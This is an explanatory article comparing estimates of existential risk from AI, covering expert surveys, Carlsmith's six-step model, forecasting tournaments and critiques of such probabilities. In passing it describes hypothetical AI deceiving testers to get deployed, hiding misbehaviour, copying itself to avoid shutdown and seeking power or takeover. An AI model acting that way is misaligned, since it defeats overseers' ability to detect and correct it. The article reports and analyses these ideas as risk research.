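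These answers shouldn't count as 241 more opinions, because the models learned from human writing, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts, researchers or forecasters. Their close agreement could give users the false impression that people agree too. A single reply from a chatbot is also unreliable, because about half of the variation between single answers appeared when the same model answered the same question again. The rest came from consistent differences between models and their settings.

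### An audience at Harvard

Kestin and Soares show how far a self-selected group can differ from a survey sample. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in a questionnaire both before and after.

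Their mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 50.5% before the talk and 56.9% afterwards, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Gave a higher estimate afterwards | Gave a lower one | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
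| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event raised the audience's average estimate by about 6 points, but that average was already 34 points above the AI researchers' before the talk. The choice of respondents may explain much of that gap, since people who attend a talk about a book with that title are unlikely to be typical. Knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to explain it, because newcomers and people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates before the talk.

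The questions also differed. Kestin and Soares used the plain wording from 2023 but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised the answers. People chose one of seven ranges instead of typing a number, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. Someone who would have typed 5%, the median researcher's answer, had to choose "5–20%" and was counted as 12.5%, while someone who would have said zero was counted as 2.5%.

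Another question in the study shows more clearly how the choice of respondents affects the results. Before the talk, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. With the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some of the difference may reflect changing opinions, since the surveys took place up to three years apart, but the voters and undergraduates answered within about a year of each other and still differed by about 30 points.

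The change after the talk is harder to interpret. People who have just heard an argument may feel pressure to say it persuaded them, even anonymously. Both authors were on stage, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The results suggest that newcomers' estimates can move by ten points or more within about an hour, so a poll taken during a week of alarming news might record opinions that won't last. The figures for experts mean very little, because only two of the ten changed their answers.

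### Which differences can be removed

Recalculating the results can remove some differences between the surveys. The AI researchers' individual answers are public, so anyone can calculate a median instead of a mean, or sort the answers into the ranges from the Harvard study. The researchers' median would fall in the 5–20% range, still two ranges below the audience's median before the talk.

Other differences can't be removed without asking people again. No calculation can separate extinction from disempowerment in the researchers' 5%, or show what the Harvard audience would have said without the assumption that companies would be unimpeded.

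Respondents disagree widely even when they answer the same question. Among the 1,321 recently published AI researchers who answered the plain wording in the same format, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In the 2022 tournament, the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters was also between estimates for the same event and deadline.

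| Median estimate | Event | Deadline | Respondents | Format | Which differences can be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023: 5% | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 1,321 authors of AI papers | Any number, given once | The deadline, roughly, because the 100-year wording also gave 5%; disempowerment can't be separated out |
| Harvard audience, 2026, before the talk: 40–60% | Extinction or disempowerment, if AI companies are largely unimpeded | None | 89 people at a public talk | One of seven ranges | The format, by sorting the researchers' answers into the same ranges; the assumption about companies can't be removed |
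| AI experts, 2022 tournament: 3% | Extinction | 2100 | About 30 experts | Any number, revised over four months | None need removing for a comparison with superforecasters |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament: 0.38% | Extinction | 2100 | 88 superforecasters | Any number, revised over four months | None need removing for a comparison with AI experts |
| College graduates: 2%, or 1 in 30 million | Extinction | 2100 | 912 college graduates | A percentage, or odds with examples of rare events | The event and deadline already match the tournament's; the effect of the format on experts is unknown |

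## How beliefs about AI lead to high or low estimates

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI itself and about how well societies cope with danger. The wording of the question can't explain the eightfold gap between their estimates. To find out which beliefs affect the estimates most, some researchers split the disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each one separately.

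### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He considers one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity permanently loses control by 2070. The systems in this scenario outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. They appear as "strategic AI" in the table below.

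Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of the whole sequence is their product:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 5.1%.

Two columns of the table show the result if each of the first five probabilities is ten percentage points lower or higher. The last column gives the median answers of superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument for the company Good Judgment, as he reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

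| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 55% | 75% | 25% |
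| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Product of all six | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12% | 0.2% |

A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, so the world could recover from the damage described in the fourth step. None of the steps specifies how many people would die.

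Leaving out the first step gives 7.9%, the figure the young man in Britain used to calculate his own risk of death. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but he did not change the six published figures.

### Small differences multiply

Someone whose probabilities are ten percentage points higher than Carlsmith's at each of the first five steps gets a total of 12%, and someone whose probabilities are ten points lower gets 1.8%. Their totals differ almost sevenfold, though neither holds a strange view about any single step. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind.

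Twelve outside reviewers of the report differed much more, with overall estimates from 0.00002% to above 77%. The lowest estimate is so low mostly because that reviewer gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, and a 0.5% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow until it disempowered humanity.

Carlsmith and the superforecasters give similar estimates of the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Multiplying the first four steps gives 13.5% on Carlsmith's figures and about 10% on the superforecasters'. They disagree about what happens after that, with Carlsmith giving the last two steps together a 38% chance and the superforecasters giving them 2%.

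Part of that difference is about values, because the sixth step is a judgment about how bad it would be for AI to take control from humanity. Carlsmith regards this as largely a question for philosophy and was reluctant to defer to forecasters on it. But the fifth step is a prediction about the world, and his figure for it is eight times the superforecasters'. They rated the first three steps as more likely than he did, so their low total doesn't come from doubting that AI will become powerful or be hard to make safe.

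### Whether more steps mean lower estimates

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps produces low estimates by itself. Many people hesitate to put any prediction above 90%. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%, although the number of steps someone writes down has no effect on the danger.

Forecasters can also find it hard to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened. At the fifth step, they have to imagine a world in which companies have released dangerous systems that have already done enormous damage. Anyone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low an estimate.

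Eli Lifland, one of the twelve reviewers, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith should ask how humanity might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid one. If safety requires six separate successes and each has a 90% chance, the chance of achieving all six is 53%, which leaves a 47% risk of failure. With this approach, the same reluctance to assign probabilities above 90% makes the risk estimate too high instead of too low.

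A reader in the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which "seems like an awful lot of confidence". Any 5% estimate implies 95% confidence that the event won't happen, so pointing this out isn't an argument for a higher number. Whether that confidence is too high depends on the evidence about the event.

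In the same discussion, Carlsmith accepted that splitting can cause errors but replied that not splitting has a cost too, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with only three steps, which gives

65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%.

The agreement with his first result proves little, since he deliberately kept his answers consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

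The superforecasters provide a slightly better test because they also estimated the whole sequence directly. Their median was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their medians for the separate steps. One of the more worried reviewers gave 65% overall, but that reviewer's estimates for the six steps multiply to 44%. Both cases fit the objection, though neither is conclusive. The product of several medians need not equal the median of everyone's products, and the reviewer may have been counting other routes to disaster. A bias of this size is also small compared with the differences between people who all used the same six steps.

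An estimate based on a single chain of events also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for the risk from power-seeking AI, and he excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence at about 12% and attributes half of it to causes other than loss of control.

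### From 3% to 17% in a year

One forum author's estimates show how much a final figure can depend on method. In 2025 the author put a probability on each of eleven claims against AI doom, such as that AI will never be a physical threat, and got a 37.5% chance of doom. The author thought this was far too high, so multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried. The result was about 3%.

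A commenter pointed out that these three factors largely determined the answer. Their product is 0.09, so even complete certainty of doom would have produced an estimate of only 9%. This happened because the calculation mistakenly multiplied the probability by the factors. Factors of this kind, called Bayes factors, should multiply the odds instead. Multiplying odds of 37.5 to 62.5 by 0.09 would have given a probability of about 5%.

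In 2026 the author went through the claims again and got 42.22%. This time the author dropped two of the adjustments and replaced the third with a weighted average, in which superforecasters' median of 0.88% had a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

The old method would have turned 42.22% into 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from the new method. The author acknowledges this and calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds, still with a 60% weight, would have given 5%. The two averaged numbers also refer to different events, because the superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Given these problems, reporting the result as 17.42% overstates its precision.

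### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023, the researchers had 11 people who were concerned about AI work with 11 who were sceptical of the danger, to find out why their estimates differed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

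The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing online and in video calls. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under the control of AI would not count.

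| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's estimates. Six members of the group lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

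The main task was to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of one concerned and one sceptical participant, the team calculated that the answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or 5%. Questions about AI's economic effects and many of its abilities would narrow the gap even less.

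An example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain why the reduction is so small. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks some alarming event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, still far below the concerned group's 20%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that resolves their disagreement, because if such a question existed, they would already disagree less.

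The two sides were also waiting for different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies or seek power. Each side would also have learned a lot if its own peers had changed their minds, which suggests that people rely partly on the judgement of those they trust.

The groups were much closer when the team asked about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a median chance of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The last of these need not kill anyone, so the groups may still disagree about mass death. But the answers show that most of the sceptics were far from considering AI harmless, and one of them wrote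 that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### AI as a tool or as an agent

Severin Field looked for similar patterns among people who work on AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he e-mailed 1,090 people, mainly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, rather than asking for probabilities.

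The answers tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought humans could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

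These are tendencies, and some people hold views from both sides. Field found that 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Most respondents knew little about the main ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (Field's summary gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, but in his detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Similarly, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always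 turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

### Whether learning about the risk raises estimates

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The cause could also run the other way. People already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who take jobs in AI safety learn its vocabulary at work. His survey can't show which came first. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

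An experiment within the survey came closer to testing whether ignorance keeps people sceptical. Field gave each participant one of four short texts: three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. If ignorance were the reason, the warnings should have made people more worried. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading is too little to learn a field.

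The Forecasting Research Institute's study is more informative. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and could summarise the other side's arguments well. Their final estimate was 0.12%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had also considered a detailed argument for concern, and they estimated 1%. The institute chose its sceptics because they doubted the danger, so other people might respond differently, and newcomers at the Harvard talk did raise their estimates. Unfamiliarity may well keep some AI researchers' estimates low, but it doesn't explain the low estimates of people who have studied the arguments at length.

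The sceptics and the concerned group seem to differ in how they judge arguments in general. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theories with many logical steps. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after the arrival of humans, who were more intelligent. The researchers traced much of the disagreement about AI itself to beliefs about how fast it will progress, what goals it will develop, how society will respond, and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

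### How fast AI will progress

Faster progress gives people less time to solve safety problems, and progress may speed up further if AI takes over the work of improving AI. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts AI-assisted Nobel discovery within a year* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would be capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Evan Hubinger's high estimate depends on this kind of self-improvement. He wrote that it was "happening faster than we thought", according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

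The case for less worry is that greater intelligence wouldn't immediately give AI power. Sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many less common tasks would still require people.

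Forecasts have since moved towards faster progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 expected general AI by 2033, although they used a different definition.

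Nine months earlier, the same panel had rated how important AI was likely to be in 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Even the new forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

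However, how soon people expect general AI doesn't explain why experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters. The superforecasters' median date for general AI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. A few weeks later, the same panel estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 0.88%, and the experts' was 2%.

### How hard it will be to control what AI wants

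The case for pessimism about alignment starts with how developers build AI. They train a system until it behaves well by some measure, without directly choosing its goals or fully understanding them. Carlsmith argues that a system with the wrong goals might behave well during testing in order to be deployed. A developer who suspects a problem may still release the system if it is very profitable or a rival is about to release a similar one.

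But good behaviour may be enough, even if nobody fully understands the goals behind it. Developers can penalise every visible attempt to gain power during training and limit what a system can do afterwards. Carlsmith finds it plausible that these measures would help a lot. He also points out that deception is a fairly specific behaviour, since the system must aim to be deployed and must escape detection by people looking for it. One of his reviewers suspected that nobody will be able to build such advanced systems without first learning how their goals work, which would solve much of the problem.

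Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and the twelve reviewers' estimates on alignment ranged from 0.1% to 95%. Alignment is one of the most uncertain steps, partly because success in aligning today's models might not carry over to systems that are much better at hiding their intentions.

### Whether society will react in time

Optimists on the 2026 expert panel expected a smaller disaster to frighten governments into action. Carlsmith also expects "a good number of warning shots" before any failure that costs a trillion dollars, and after such a failure, companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent another. The forum author whose estimate rose to 17.42% still became more hopeful that people would identify and stop a dangerous system, raising the chance from 20% to 30%. Recent AI incidents had stopped short of catastrophe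 and prompted AI companies and government officials to look for ways to prevent more.

Pessimists reply that warnings may not come in a useful form. Nate Soares, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks that only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to cause a major disaster but still weak enough for people to correct. He also expects governments and companies to respond incompetently, even to a clear warning. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until seeking power openly was worth the risk. He also notes that a company that accepts delays or weaker products for safety may lose ground to a careless one. Carlsmith compares the problem with climate change, where countries have struggled to cooperate despite decades of warnings. Another reviewer considered that comparison misleading, because far more people and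 companies can emit carbon dioxide than can build the most advanced AI.

The incidents so far support the optimists in one respect, because visible failures have come while AI is still fairly limited. Axios noted in September 2026 that, according to that year's International AI Safety Report, existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. It is less clear that attention to these failures leads to solutions. Training a model to stop one kind of visible misbehaviour may fix the underlying problem, or it may teach the model to hide it.

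### How hard it is to kill most people

An AI system that escaped human control and tried to kill everyone might still fail. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined in 2025 how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or extreme changes to the climate. They judged that this would be extremely difficult but did not rule it out. An AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get help from people or hide its actions from them, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 820,000 survivors. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to use the resources needed to kill them.

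One reply is that earlier dangers did not adapt to people's efforts to survive them. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI would work against attempts to stop it. Survivors of a first disaster might therefore face a second one. An AI would also not necessarily have to aim at extinction to cause it. Humans wiped out many large mammals without planning to, by hunting them and taking over their land.

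RAND's findings are a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than other AI disasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary guessed that extinction was about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. But someone who accepts the argument about remote survivors has little reason to lower their estimate of their own chance of dying. In a disaster that kills 99.99% of humanity, the average person's risk of dying is almost the same as in an extinction, and a disaster that killed half of humanity would still kill about 4 billion people.

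## How far the estimates can be checked

When two people disagree about a risk, one way to choose between them is to compare the accuracy of their past forecasts. A common test is calibration, which compares the probabilities a forecaster gave with how often the events happened. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 50 events a 20% chance. If 10 of them happened, her forecasts were well calibrated. If 25 happened, her probabilities were much too low. Her calibration can't be judged from a single forecast, because a 20% chance is consistent with the event either happening or not.

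AI has never killed a large part of humanity, so there are no past cases to check these estimates against. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Across 300 planets like Earth, the experts' estimate would mean about nine extinctions and the superforecasters' about one, so an observer could see which group was closer. We can't make that comparison with only one planet.

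Waiting to see what happens would not do much to test the estimates, because nobody could check them after an extinction, and survival is only weak evidence for a lower estimate. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives the ten years, the first person had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so the result favours the second person's estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

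### The argument that the estimates are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, concluded in July 2024 that governments should not base policy on such numbers. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they first argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability alone isn't one. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, for example, people would ask for the evidence. They describe three ways a forecaster could provide such evidence and think all three fail for AI.

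A forecaster can support an estimate with similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they choose. Political events are harder to forecast, but someone estimating in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could still look at failed negotiations, or at countries that had left other international agreements. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

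A forecaster can also work from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress or politics. Some researchers estimate how much computing power general AI would need by assuming that it would need as much as the human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation. It also doesn't help predict whether people would keep control of the AI.

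Without past cases or a theory, the only reason to trust a forecaster is a good record. But someone who predicts elections well may not do so well with events quite unlike elections. It is also very hard to tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, before the more accurate one was 95% likely to have the higher score.

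The number of questions needed is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, which makes the comparison depend heavily on luck. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Even 1,000 is far more than the 172 questions in the whole 2022 tournament.

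For questions about distant dates, the tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will work less well in future, because forecasters can now aim at the medians from 2022. Forecasters in a second tournament might then agree more closely without any new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. One scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but almost no penalty for overstating a rare danger, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

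They don't object to research on these forecasts, or in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. They would like governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, and to adopt policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think these would probably increase the risk.

### Replies to the argument

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered a month later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman points out that words such as "negligible" are forecasts too, and that people take them to mean very different probabilities. A number at least makes it clear what someone is claiming.

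Decisions also imply estimates of risk. If a town refuses to pay $1 million for a wall that would prevent $100 million of flood damage, it is acting as though the chance of a flood is below 1%. A government that does nothing about AI is treating the risk as too small to justify acting. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a forecast, and Hickman asks by how much. One reader of the 2024 essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that governments should also check that their policies would be adequate if the risk turned out to be high.

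These replies are stronger against the essay's policy advice than against its criticism of the estimates. The town's refusal shows what the town assumes about floods, but not how likely a flood is. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Better forecasts wouldn't settle whether that political principle is right.

People also estimate other risks that have few precedents. Hickman cites James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting a modern American election from only the results before 1804. Acton still thought it worth trying, partly because it makes people ask which events would raise the risk, but that doesn't show that people estimate the risk of nuclear war well. Hickman's other example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021,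 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before it happened, while some news outlets were publishing articles that said it wouldn't. This shows that a crowd can do well on an unusual event when the deadline is close and relevant news keeps arriving, but forecasters of extinction by 2100 have neither advantage.

Another reader pointed out that a risk estimate depends on what people are expected to do about the risk, a problem that more accurate forecasts wouldn't solve. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity is lower if we expect people to divert it, but that doesn't mean nobody needs to prepare. A government needs to know the risk both with and without a given measure. For AI, the risk without a measure is hard to define, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. Probabilities still have some use here, although the reader concluded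 that they have none. In the epidemic study by Williams and colleagues, experts estimated the risk with and without two specific safeguards. MIT's Delphi panel compared the risk with and without "pragmatic" efforts, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the panel's members may have imagined different policies.

Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position in November 2026, when they and a colleague launched a research organisation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think it can transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test regularly whether it can. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the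 papers that AI agents had written. They also want society to get better at withstanding harm from AI, since they expect very capable models to remain widely available. This emphasis on measurable milestones and broad defences is consistent with what two of them recommended in 2024.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but researchers can score the short-range forecasts that the same people made. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions that had answers by 2025, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

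But the typical forecaster did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individual forecasters, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

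| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

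Forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not expect too little of technology in general. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

Earlier results for AI were similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

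The AI experts' better results in the table are only weak evidence that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. All four results concern how quickly AI gets better at tests, and people can be wrong about that but right about whether AI will kill anyone. By 2026, superforecasters expected general AI slightly sooner than experts did, but still gave lower estimates of the chance of mass death.

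The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores don't show whether the worried or the sceptical forecasters are more reliable. The scores were based on only 38 questions, so they are a rough measure of each person's skill, and the check could have missed a modest link.

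The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. For one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The answers will show more about the speed of AI progress than about its danger. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for better forecasting tournaments, says that long-term debates tend to stall because "we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

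### Two tests in biology

One forecast in the epidemic study by Williams and colleagues proved wrong within months, because AI matched the top virologists at least five years before the median respondent expected. The experts' baseline risk for 2028 therefore rested partly on a wrong date. However, nobody has tested whether an AI with this ability makes an epidemic five times as likely, as the median expert thought, so the result does not confirm the size of the danger.

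Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a laboratory trial in 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks in molecular biology. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the share of novices who would finish all three tasks.

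| | Median forecast, all 77 | Superforecasters | Virologists | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 8% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 16% | 40% | 5.2% |

AI made no statistically significant difference. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although the groups were small.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test of virology and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. These errors were in opposite directions, so they don't indicate whether current estimates are too high or too low. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more useful. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 11% of beginners with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2030.

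Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the outcome and re-estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% a year. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their answers also moved closer together, which hardly happened during the four months of argument in the 2022 tournament. A concrete result may reduce disagreement more than debate does, but the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, so some may have moved towards the group.

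### What the break-in at Hugging Face shows

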